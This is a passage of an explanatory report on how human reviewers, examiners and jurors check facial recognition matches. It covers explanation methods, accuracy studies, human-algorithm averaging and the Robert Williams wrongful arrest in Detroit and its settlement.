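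Research on faces supports their criticism of added explanations. Heatmap methods vary widely in how faithfully they reflect what the model used, and a written reason may come from a different model. Their claim about accuracy is harder to establish for faces, because the numbers a network uses to represent a face have no ready meaning for people, unlike age or previous convictions.

Some researchers have tried to build face recognition systems that are easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues mention a module that produces maps as part of recognition, but developers must include it when they train the network, so a police force could not add it to a product it had already bought. The XAIface toolkit contains a classifier that adds up contributions from patches of the face, such as the forehead, cheeks and eyes. In one example, the forehead and the left corner of the mouth contributed most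 to a correct match, while the eyes counted against it.

A patch-by-patch comparison is easier to follow than a single score, but a neural network still produces the numbers that describe each patch. A reviewer can learn that the left cheek supported a match without learning what was similar about it. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues also found the explanations most useful for high-confidence decisions, with a strict setting that can leave out ambiguous pairs, where a reviewer most needs an explanation. Garrett and Rudin could reply that glass-box face recognition is underdeveloped because police have been willing to buy black boxes, and that this is a reason to require glass-box systems.

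Even a fully interpretable model might not help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Only some could see how the model calculated its prediction. People found it easier to predict what a simple, visible model would do, but those who could see the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. An interpretable model is therefore not enough to ensure that a busy reviewer relies on it to the right degree. This doesn't weaken the argument that defendants have a right to examine the evidence against them, since a defence expert has more time and a stronger motive to find errors than someone estimating prices online.

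### When an explanation makes errors easier to catch

Research on other tasks shows that explanations can increase over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate with the system's help than people who saw only its answer and confidence.

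*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when an explanation made checking the answer much easier than doing the task themselves. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a large maze unaided takes effort, but when the AI highlights its proposed path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. Explanations that were hard to check did not help as much. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

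By this standard, a heatmap that highlights the eyes is a poor explanation of a face match. The reviewer still has to compare the eyes, and the colours don't make that easier. A heatmap that highlights sunglasses or a shadow is much more useful, because the reviewer can see at once that the match depends on something other than the face.

Written reasons can also make some errors obvious. Estrada-Real and colleagues describe cases where the photographs contained several people and a model's explanation showed that it had compared the wrong ones. A score of 0.1 would not have revealed this. A reviewer can also easily see that a claim about an ear is unsupported if the photograph doesn't show the ear clearly. But each claim takes time to check, and a reviewer who confirms the first few may assume that the rest are right.

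More importantly, a path that reaches a maze's exit without crossing a wall is correct, but two photographs can share every feature listed in an explanation and still show different people. The search selected the candidate because the faces looked alike, so a list of similarities is likely whether or not the match is true. Suppose the nose and jawline are similar in 95% of true matches and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so confirming those similarities should barely change the reviewer's opinion.

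Differences can be much more informative than similarities. If one person has a scar or an ear shape that the other could not have, and neither age nor image quality explains it, the match is wrong however many similarities there are. An explanation that showed reviewers the most suspicious differences would therefore give them something useful to check. CorrRISE can already mark the regions that lower a pair's score, but its developers evaluated the maps by their effect on the algorithm's accuracy. An experiment with people is needed to test whether such maps would help a reviewer reject a false match.

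## Examiners and reviewers who judge without seeing the algorithm's answer

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw the algorithm's output before they decided. A reviewer who compares the faces without seeing that output can give an independent second opinion. The value of that opinion depends on whether the reviewer notices differences that the algorithm missed or is misled by the same resemblance.

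### What untrained reviewers catch

Edakoth and colleagues had 801 untrained people judge false matches made by four commercial algorithms, without showing them the algorithms' decisions. They started with good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people and set four thresholds for each algorithm, with false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, which made the test as hard as their photographs allowed.

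Each reviewer judged 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms, of which nine were false matches and three were true ones. The reviewers had no time limit and rated their certainty on a seven-step scale like the one Howard and colleagues used. "Not sure" was again counted as "different".

The acceptance rates mentioned earlier, 8.5% and 21%, are for the false matches in the lowest and highest bands. Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. For the highest band, these rates give:

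- sensitivity: d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.21) = 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25
- criterion: c = −½ [z(0.67) + z(0.21)] = −½ (0.44 − 0.81) = 0.18

The published figures are 1.24 and 0.18, and the small difference is due to rounding. In the lowest band, sensitivity was 1.81 and the criterion was 0.46.

The simplest explanation for the lower criterion in the highest band is that the faces in that band looked more alike. Edakoth and colleagues instead interpret it as a weaker tendency to answer "different". But the reviewers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band each came from, so they could not have applied a different standard to each band. All three calculations also use the same true matches, so the hit rate is fixed and any rise in false alarms lowers the criterion by half as much as it lowers sensitivity. The two measures fell in that proportion here.

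Reviewers were about eight times as likely to say "same" about a true match as about a false match from the lowest band, but only 3.2 times as likely when the false match came from the highest band. In the earlier hypothetical search of a million faces, the threshold had a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 4.5% of the faces above it belonged to culprits. If one of these reviewers said "same" about such a face, the probability that it was the culprit's would rise to only about 13%.

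Reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the true matches, so an agency that dropped every match they doubted would lose many correct leads. The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked true matches with unusually low scores. Reviewers saw three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

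A stricter threshold leaves only the false matches that the algorithm rated most similar, and these tend to look more alike to people too.

The next table applies the reviewers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people. The acceptance rate for the middle band is calculated from its published sensitivity and criterion.

| False match rates at the edges of the band | False matches in the band | Share that reviewers accept | False matches that get past a reviewer |
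|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

With the most lenient threshold, reviewers would see the false matches from all three bands and let about 88 through. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, they would see only those in the last row and let about two through, so a stricter threshold still protects innocent people better overall. But if an agency assumed that reviewers would catch 91.5% of errors at a strict threshold, as they do at a lenient one, it would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about two and a half.

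Reviewers' detection rate fell from 91.5% to 79%, so Edakoth and colleagues overstate the decline when they write that detection rates "dropped by more than half". Reviewers' error rate more than doubled over the same change.

Police searches of large galleries can turn up even closer lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues had too few photographs to test false matches above their strictest threshold, but they expect reviewers to do worse on such matches. Their photographs were also much clearer than most surveillance stills.

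People may find it easier to correct an algorithm's missed matches than its false matches. Barragan and colleagues point out that an algorithm can miss a match because of an injury, makeup, a mask or a poor photograph, and a reviewer can often see the cause. A false match at a strict threshold is more likely to involve two people who share noticeable features.

### Why some algorithms are easier to check

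The four algorithms were about equally accurate, and each missed no more than 1% of true matches at any threshold. But reviewers found some algorithms' false matches harder to catch than others'. The published sensitivities and criteria imply that, in the highest band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely more than others on the features that people use. If an algorithm doesn't use the shape of the ears, for example, a reviewer who looks at them can catch some of its errors, but if it relies on the same general appearance as the reviewer, its errors will look convincing. They recommend that agencies consider this overlap as well as accuracy when choosing an algorithm.

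The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment can't show which algorithm to buy. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the highest band, and some pairs appeared in the tests for two algorithms, so there were only nine different pairs. One exceptionally close pair of lookalikes could make an algorithm seem much harder to check than it is.

It is also unclear how far people and algorithms agree about which strangers look alike. Mueller and colleagues found moderate agreement on non-matching pairs. But when psychologists at the University of New South Wales and their colleagues gave a forensic proficiency test to 177 people and ten open-source neural networks, pairs of strangers that looked more alike to people tended to get slightly lower similarity scores from the networks (average correlation −0.19). The test included only seven pairs of strangers, so this may not be true of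 strangers in general.

Better reviewers may agree with algorithms more often. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) describes research in which 4,000 people judged how similar faces looked. Those who were better at recognizing faces matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often. This could be because skilled people and good algorithms are both right more often. But if they also make the same mistakes, a skilled reviewer's agreement with an algorithm is weaker evidence than the reviewer's accuracy suggests.

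### Averaging a person's rating with an algorithm's

If a reviewer rates a pair of faces without seeing the algorithm's score, an agency can average the rating with the score instead of only asking the reviewer to approve or reject the match. According to Fysh and Bindemann, O'Toole and colleagues achieved near-perfect accuracy in 2007 by combining the judgements of people and algorithms. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues extended the method to professional examiners.

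The researchers asked 184 people to rate 20 difficult pairs of faces from −3 to +3. The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

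| Who or what judged the pairs | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 professionals trained to make quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm (2017) | 0.96 |
| One examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 1.00 |

Averaging an examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's scores gave better results than averaging the judgments of two examiners. Averaging an examiner's judgments with the scores of a 2015 algorithm, which was only as accurate as the students, brought no improvement.

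The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the test had only 12 same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs. AUC compares each same-person pair with each different-person pair, which gives 96 comparisons, and the algorithm alone ranked all but four of these correctly. An AUC of 1 also means only that some cut-off would separate the matches from the non-matches. A detective would still need to know which cut-off to use.

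Barragan and colleagues suspect that people improved on algorithms in earlier research mainly by recovering missed matches. If so, the same method would do less to protect innocent suspects from false matches. When NIST announced the 2018 results, it noted that examiners did not combine their judgements with AI in real forensic casework.

A small example shows how averaging can help or fail. Suppose an algorithm and two reviewers rate four pairs of faces on the same scale, and two of the pairs match.

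| Pair | Algorithm | Reviewer A | Average with A | Reviewer B | Average with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, same person | 0 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 2, same person | +3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 3, different people | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| 4, different people | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | +1 | −1 |

The algorithm and Reviewer A each have an AUC of 0.75, but they make different mistakes. Pairs 1 and 2 are matches, and pairs 3 and 4 are not. The algorithm rates pair 3 above pair 1, and Reviewer A rates pair 4 above pair 2. Averaging their ratings puts both matches above both non-matches, which raises the AUC to 1. Reviewer B has an AUC of 0.5 and confidently rejects pair 1, the match that the algorithm also rated too low. Averaging the algorithm's ratings with Reviewer B's lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.5.

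Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, looked for the point at which a less accurate person stops being useful. They used ratings from 73 people, including 27 examiners and 32 students, who had compared 84 pairs for 30 seconds each. To put an algorithm's similarity score s on the human scale, they used:

ŝ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

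Here s_min and s_max are the algorithm's lowest and highest scores, and h_min and h_max are the ends of the human rating scale. If scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and ratings from −3 to +3, a score of 0.5 becomes 0. The researchers averaged the converted score with the person's rating.

Averaging a person's judgments with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, and averaging generally improved on that if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 lower. With the 2018 data, averaging still helped when the person's AUC was up to 0.188 below the algorithm's.

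When the researchers averaged each of the 73 people's answers with the algorithm's, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. In the 2018 data, averaging everyone with the algorithm gave a mean AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.958 for the algorithm alone. Phillips and colleagues therefore propose averaging only when the person's accuracy is close enough to the algorithm's, and otherwise using the algorithm's answer. This rule raised the mean AUC to 0.969 on the 84 pairs and 0.975 on the 2018 pairs.

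Those gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its benefit on the same data. An agency would have to test its reviewers first, and they might perform differently on new cases. Whether the algorithm is more accurate than its human partner can also depend on the photographs. The algorithm that scored 0.947 on the 84 pairs came from the same 2015 research as the one that only equalled the students in 2018.

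Equal weights may partly explain the failure with weaker reviewers. In theory, a formula that gave less weight to a less accurate person's opinion could still benefit from it. Bartlett and colleagues' results suggest that people do not find suitable weights on their own.

Averaging can also hide strong disagreement, a drawback these accuracy figures do not show. Suppose an examiner finds an ear shape that rules the suspect out and gives the pair −3, while the algorithm gives it +3. The average of 0 suggests uncertainty, even though the examiner may have found decisive evidence. Under the selective rule, the algorithm decides alone if the reviewer performs too poorly. That may be more accurate, but it removes the human check the reviewer was supposed to provide.

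### Faces too small to check

An independent opinion adds almost nothing if the image does not show enough of the face. In *Peepers & Pixels*, the low-resolution experiment mentioned earlier, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) gave 100 untrained people 320 pairs, each with one clear booking photograph and one reduced to low resolution. They deliberately chose difficult pairs and gave participants 15 seconds for each.

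| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's average certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

As the distance between the pupils shrank from 30 pixels to 10, accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points, but certainty fell by only about two. Participants also spent less time on the smallest faces, about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 for the largest, and did not seem to realise how little they could tell from them.

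People may have scored 35.9% without being systematically wrong. At five pixels, they were right on 29% of matching pairs and 43% of non-matching ones, which adds up to 72%. For someone who guessed on every pair, always answering either "same" or "different", the two accuracies would add up to about 100%, however often they chose each answer. Some participants answered "unsure" or ran out of time, and if those responses counted as incorrect, they would lower both figures. The choice of difficult pairs may also have lowered accuracy, because ArcFace, the algorithm in the table, did even worse at this size.

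At ten pixels, ArcFace was still right about 95% of the time, while people did no better than chance. The conditions were favourable, since the original photographs were front-facing and evenly lit and the researchers had only reduced their resolution.

### Whether training protects a reviewer

Training and experience do not guarantee accuracy. White and colleagues found that passport officers did no better than students on candidate lists. Facial examiners have a stronger record, especially when they can work in their usual way. In the proficiency test that compared people with ten neural networks, 16 examiners averaged an AUC of 0.91, 37 super-recognisers and the networks both averaged 0.88, and novices averaged 0.76. Nineteen forensic laboratories submitted joint answers and reached 0.97.

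Examiners and super-recognisers were about equally accurate, but super-recognisers' errors were more dangerous. Nearly a third of those errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person, and examiners made no errors of this kind. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" more often (9% of pairs, compared with 0.3%) and spent longer on the 20 comparisons (an average of 8.7 hours, compared with 1.1). When earlier researchers allowed only two seconds per pair, examiners did no better than students.

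Examiners also made few confident errors in the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, giving the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of pairs that showed different people. But their ability varied widely, and at least one examiner was less accurate than the median student. An agency therefore can't infer a reviewer's ability from their job title.

The examiners' advantage extends to some difficult photographs. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people when one of the two faces wore a mask. *The effect of facial ageing on forensic facial image comparison* (2024) reports a similar result for photographs taken 10 to 30 years apart. The professionals also made fewer confident errors, but they were no better than untrained people at estimating age.

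Comparing faces well and resisting an algorithm's wrong answer are different skills. Ng tested both in 28 professionals, most of them facial examiners, and 28 novices of similar age and the same gender mix. Participants first judged each of 40 pairs of faces and rated their confidence. They then saw a label supposedly produced by AI, rated how much they trusted it, and could change their answer. Half the labels were wrong, and participants knew only that the system's reliability was unknown.

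| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a right label | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy with a wrong label | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Average trust in a right label, out of 100 | 55 | 72 |
| Average trust in a wrong label, out of 100 | 35 | 52 |

Professionals were significantly more accurate than novices when the label was right, but not when it was wrong (p = 0.196). Professionals' accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, while novices' accuracy was 19 points lower. The larger gap does not show that wrong labels harmed professionals more, because right labels could also have widened it by prompting people to correct mistaken first answers.

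Professionals were less trusting than novices and changed their answers less often overall, but they were almost as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the label was wrong. They did so 14.8% of the time for matching pairs, compared with 15.5% for novices. For non-matching pairs, the figures were 8.8% and 9.4%. Both groups trusted wrong labels less than right ones, so some participants may have followed labels they doubted.

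This small online experiment left out much of what seems to make examiners reliable. Participants had to answer "match" or "non-match", whereas an examiner in a real case could call the comparison inconclusive. Real systems are also seldom wrong half the time, so professionals might trust them more than they trusted Ng's labels. The results show that expertise alone doesn't make people immune to wrong advice, but they don't measure how often an examiner would follow it after a full forensic comparison.

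Ng's participants judged independently before they saw the label, but some then abandoned a correct judgement. Asking reviewers to judge first is therefore not enough if only their final answer counts. An agency that records the first answer can at least see when a reviewer changed it after learning the algorithm's answer. Blind verification goes further by keeping the algorithm's answer from the person doing the check.

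## A wrongful arrest in Detroit and the rules that followed

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, helped represent him when he sued. Its case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, describes his arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false facial recognition match. The lawsuit produced police records and sworn testimony that show what each person involved knew about the match. Williams's lawyers hired the three experts whose reports explain most of this evidence, so their conclusions support his side.

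### From a poor image to one name

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security contractor gave police the video and three stills. Five months later, Detroit police sent the stills to the Michigan State Police, where an examiner named Jennifer Coulson chose one and cropped out the other people.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) estimates that the face she searched measured only about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told King, a biometrics researcher, that false matches become much more likely when that distance is below 35 pixels. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, ArcFace was almost always right at 15 to 20 pixels, but those faces were evenly lit and looking at the camera. The thief's face was turned to one side, in shadow and partly hidden by his cap.

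The state's database held about 49 million images, including booking photographs and pictures from current and expired driving licences. Two algorithms searched it, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. His newer licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. A separate FBI search returned no candidates.

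King argues that these results should have raised doubts. The missing licence photograph is the strongest warning, because the algorithm that listed Williams had two good photographs of him and found only the older one similar enough to return. His absence from the other algorithm's list matters less, because that algorithm dated from about 2011 and King doubts it could have handled such a poor image.

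In *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner testified that the software displayed a score directly below each photograph. She knew that the score measured similarity and that the list ran from most to least similar, but she said she did not look at the scores. She also knew that Williams was missing from the other list but did not act on this, and she did not check whether his licence was current.

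Coulson relied on her own comparison of the faces. In her 2019 notes, published as the Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024), she rated the image "Poor" and listed eight of 13 facial features as wholly or partly hidden. She wrote that the other five, including the nose and mouth, "appear to be consistent", and recorded no differences. Testifying four years later, she also cited the position of the ear tips as a similarity, although she had noted that the ears were not fully visible. Such similarities were weak evidence because the search had covered 49 million images.

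The material King received did not include Williams's score. King suspects the score was low enough to suggest a false match but could not confirm this. The case therefore can't show whether paying attention to the score would have stopped Coulson from choosing Williams.

### What reached the detective

Everyone who handled the match after Coulson knew less about the search than she did.

| Person | What they had | What they did |
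|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | The still, both candidate lists and the scores | Chose Williams |
| Her senior colleague | The still, Williams's photograph and a printed warning | Approved the choice |
| Detroit detective | The same report and warning | Put Williams in a photo lineup |
| Security contractor's employee | A still, and the knowledge that facial recognition had found a suspect | Picked Williams |
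| Magistrate | A warrant request that reported a "hit" | Authorised the arrest |

The senior colleague approved the match four minutes after receiving it. She did not have the candidate lists, so she could judge whether the two faces looked alike but not whether someone else looked more like the thief. Detroit's crime intelligence unit then forwarded the report to a detective without comparing the faces itself.

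The report stated in capital letters that it was "NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and did not provide probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. But the same warning would have applied to an excellent match. The facts that made this one especially doubtful, such as the image's "Poor" rating and the eight hidden features, were in notes that Coulson did not send to Detroit.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May 2019, did not ask for more information. He had been a detective for five weeks and had received no detective training, according to *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2023). Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, also found that Detroit's analysts poorly understood the scores. One testified that he did not know what a similarity score meant and that detectives did not receive it. The unit's manager had to ask the state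 police about a score of 663 and learned that the maximum was 1,000.

In an earlier case, a Detroit sergeant asked an analyst how accurate a match was. She told him to say that the man was in the "top scoring row", which she said had the highest level of accuracy. But a high rank alone does not show that a match is accurate.

### A witness who had not seen the theft

Bussa used Katherine Johnston for the photo lineup, not the employees who were in the store during the theft. Johnston worked for the store's security contractor and had seen the theft only on video. She already knew that facial recognition had found a suspect. In July 2019, another detective showed her six photographs while Bussa, who knew which one was Williams, stayed in the room. She compared them with a still from the video and picked Williams after seven minutes.

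Bussa's warrant request stated that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that Johnston had seen the suspect take the watches. It did not make clear that she had seen him only on video, or mention that the employees who had been there were not cooperating. A careful reader could have found some of the problems, because the attached papers included the state police report, with its warning, and Johnston's own account, which mentioned the video.

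Nobody interviewed Williams before police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When investigators showed him the stills, he held one beside his face to show that he was not the man, according to Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology*. Four days after the arrest, the detective on the case concluded that Williams was right.

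### Why the lineup added so little evidence

*Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023) lists ten problems with Johnston's identification. Kovera, a psychologist at John Jay College in New York, argues that the lineup was biased before Johnston saw it. Software had chosen Williams from millions of photographs because he resembled the man in the still. Police had chosen the other five men from saved photographs without a comparable search, so Williams was probably the closest match even though he was innocent.

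In Argueta and colleagues' lineup experiment, larger galleries led witnesses to pick innocent strangers more often. Michigan's database was about 2,000 times as large as the biggest gallery in that experiment.

An experiment that Kovera cites can illustrate how much a lookalike weakens a lineup. People compared a live person with ten photographs. When that person's photograph was included, 67% picked it, and when it was not, 38% picked somebody else. If those mistakes fell evenly on the ten innocent faces, about 4% of participants would pick each one, making them about 18 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If all the mistakes fell on an innocent lookalike, they would be only 1.8 times as likely to pick the guilty suspect.

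Suppose a facial recognition lead has a 5% chance of being correct before the lineup. If the witness picks the suspect, that chance rises to about 48% in the even lineup but to less than 9% in the one with the lookalike. Most real lineups would fall between these extremes.

Johnston's choice was even less independent than an ordinary witness's. Someone who had met the thief might have remembered his height, voice or face from another angle. Johnston had only the footage that police already had, and the software had searched a still from it. If the thief looked like Williams in that still, she and the software could both make the same mistake.

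She also had reason to expect the culprit to be in the lineup. In another experiment Kovera cites, researchers staged an act of vandalism, then showed witnesses a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked someone, compared with 33% of those told that he might not be. The detective did tell Johnston that the culprit might be absent, but Kovera cites research showing that this warning works less well when witnesses have already received a suggestion that he is present.

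Kovera also treats the seven minutes as a sign of error, since accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. This argument is less convincing, because that research concerns people identifying someone from memory. Johnston was comparing photographs, a task on which facial examiners tend to do better when they take longer.

### How a witness can hide the algorithm's part

In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (Denver Law Review, 2025), Rouse describes a more general version of this problem. Police run a facial recognition search, put one of the people it returns in a lineup and ask a witness to choose. If the witness picks that person, prosecutors present only the witness's identification. Rouse calls this "witness-washing" because it makes a result that began with an algorithm look like an ordinary human judgement.

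Neither the defence nor the court then has a reason to examine the software. Rouse found only three US appeal decisions that had examined police facial recognition since 2001, and none assessed its reliability. He estimates that police use it in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year, a wide range that reflects how little is known about undisclosed searches.

Williams's case only partly fits the argument, because Bussa told the magistrate about the "hit" and so did not hide the use of the algorithm. But he presented the match and Johnston's choice as two pieces of evidence, without explaining how much the second depended on the first. Disclosing that police used facial recognition is therefore not enough to prevent such double counting.

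A real eyewitness can also confirm a lookalike in good faith. Rouse describes Richard Jones, who spent almost two decades in prison for a robbery after a witness identified him. The witness later saw photographs of Jones and another man side by side and could not tell them apart. Facial recognition played no part in that conviction, but it can routinely find such lookalikes.

### The reply that a match is only a lead

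Police often reply that a match is only an investigative lead and that officers must find other evidence before making an arrest. This was the official position in Williams's case and was stated in a warning on the report. Coulson objected in her testimony when a lawyer said that her search had "identified" Williams. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. King also concludes that the software worked as the state police had configured it, finding similar faces for people to check.

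The reply correctly describes how police should use a match, but not what Detroit police did. A weak lead can still be worth investigating, and asking Williams where he had been might have cleared him. Tarrant reports, however, that Bussa knew the match was not probable cause but believed that a match plus an identification was enough. Bussa considered the lineup to be the further investigation that the warning required.

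Bussa testified that a captain told him to request a warrant based on the match alone, before any lineup, and let prosecutors decide. The captain said he did not remember the conversation and that a match alone would not have been enough.

A Maryland appeals court reasoned in 2017 that the reliability of a facial recognition match does not matter, because the match only guides investigators and is not evidence at trial. That reasoning works only if investigators then find evidence that does not depend on the match, and in Williams's case they had none.

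### What the settlement changed

Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the full terms, several of which address specific failures in his case.

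| Rule in the settlement | What happened to Williams |
|---|---|
| Police may search only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion | The crime was shoplifting |
| A lineup requires reliable evidence against the suspect besides the match | Police had only the match |
| The witness must have seen the suspect in person | Johnston had watched a video |
| Nobody who knows which photograph shows the suspect may be present | Bussa stayed in the room |
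| Police may not tell the witness about the facial recognition search | Johnston knew about it |
| An arrest requires reliable evidence besides a match and a lineup | Police had no such evidence |

Detroit had already limited the types of crime in 2019, when it stopped using facial recognition for thefts. In August 2023, the city's police chief had also announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect could have committed the crime. The settlement made such requirements enforceable in court for four years and barred the department from weakening the new protections during that time.

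Two examiners and a supervisor must now agree on a lead, and two commanders must approve any arrest that follows from it. The report to the detective must include the original image and describe anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face. It must also warn that every result is wrong if the culprit is not in the database. Police must attach the report to any warrant request.

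Bussa would have learned much more about the poor image from the new report. It must also state how many other photographs of the suspect are in the database and when they were taken. But the rules don't require it to state whether the search returned those photographs, so Bussa could have learned that Williams had a newer licence photograph without learning that it was missing from the candidate lists. The form also has no space for the suspect's score or rank. This avoids giving detectives a number they may misunderstand, but it would also have kept Bussa from seeing that the software ranked eight other candidates above Williams.

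The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls Detroit's policies the best in the country for police who insist on using the technology, which the organisation still considers deeply problematic. How well the policies work depends partly on how commanders interpret "independent" evidence. The approval form lists witness statements as an example, but a statement can fail to be independent if the witness already knows about the match.

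Little public evidence shows whether Detroit has complied. The agreement gave the department 180 days to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. If police had no independent evidence, they had to notify the prosecutor. The ACLU's case page lists no results from this review. It also lists no court filings after the settlement, so there is no sign of a dispute over enforcement, but this does not show that officers are following the rules.

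### Other wrongful arrests

In another Detroit case, police arrested 25-year-old Michael Oliver in 2019 after a false match, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU of Michigan said this was apparently the second known case of its kind in the United States. Bussa also worked on Oliver's case, and Tarrant argues that it should have led Bussa's supervisors to watch his work more closely before another error occurred.

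After a carjacking in 2023, police ran a facial recognition search on a woman's face from surveillance video and put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a lineup, where an eyewitness picked her. According to Rouse, Woodruff was eight months pregnant, while the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not. Officers arrested her in front of her children, and she spent 11 hours in jail. Requiring an eyewitness would not have prevented this arrest, but checking the suspect against the victim's description might have.

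King counted five documented wrongful arrests in the United States by May 2023, all of Black men. Woodruff's case became public that August and raised the total at that time to at least six. Six cases are too few to calculate how the risk varies by race, but the pattern is consistent with tests in which algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces.

The count cannot show how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because that would require knowing how many searches police made, how many arrests followed and how many of the people arrested were innocent. Most known cases came to light because someone could prove the error and make it public. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a lineup often face strong pressure to plead guilty. If an innocent person pleads guilty, the case may look like a success for the technology.

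Known wrongful arrests also don't include false matches that reviewers caught or true matches they rejected. These cases can show how over-reliance leads to an arrest, but not whether reviewers trust matches too much on average. If Coulson had decided that none of the 486 candidates was the thief, there would have been no arrest and no lawsuit to reveal her reasons.

The record of Williams's case is unusually detailed, but it leaves much of Coulson's reasoning unknown. Lawyers questioned her almost four years after the search, when she no longer remembered how many candidates she had compared or whether she had continued after the ninth. She said she ignored the scores, but the software had shown her the faces in order of similarity, and nobody recorded how that order affected her choice.

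## Jurors, algorithms and pictures of the evidence

Robert Williams's case ended before trial, so no jury had to decide how much weight to give his face match. Few juries make that decision, partly because prosecutors may present only a witness's identification, a practice Rouse calls witness-washing. Jurors who hear about a match have to weigh it without having used the software.

Researchers usually study jurors through mock trials, in which people read or watch a court case and give a verdict. Nobody appears to have published results from a mock trial that varies how an expert explains a face match. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (Sanford, 2025), a student project at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, comes closest. Participants at the university would read a trial transcript in which the main evidence is an eyewitness, a facial recognition match or physical evidence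 unrelated to faces, then give a verdict and answer questions about their trust in technology. The published summary contains no results.

This design could show whether jurors convict more readily on a face match than on eyewitness testimony, but not whether a score or heatmap changes their minds, because it does not vary the explanation. The best evidence on that question comes from studies of other kinds of forensic comparison.

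### A bullet-matching algorithm in court

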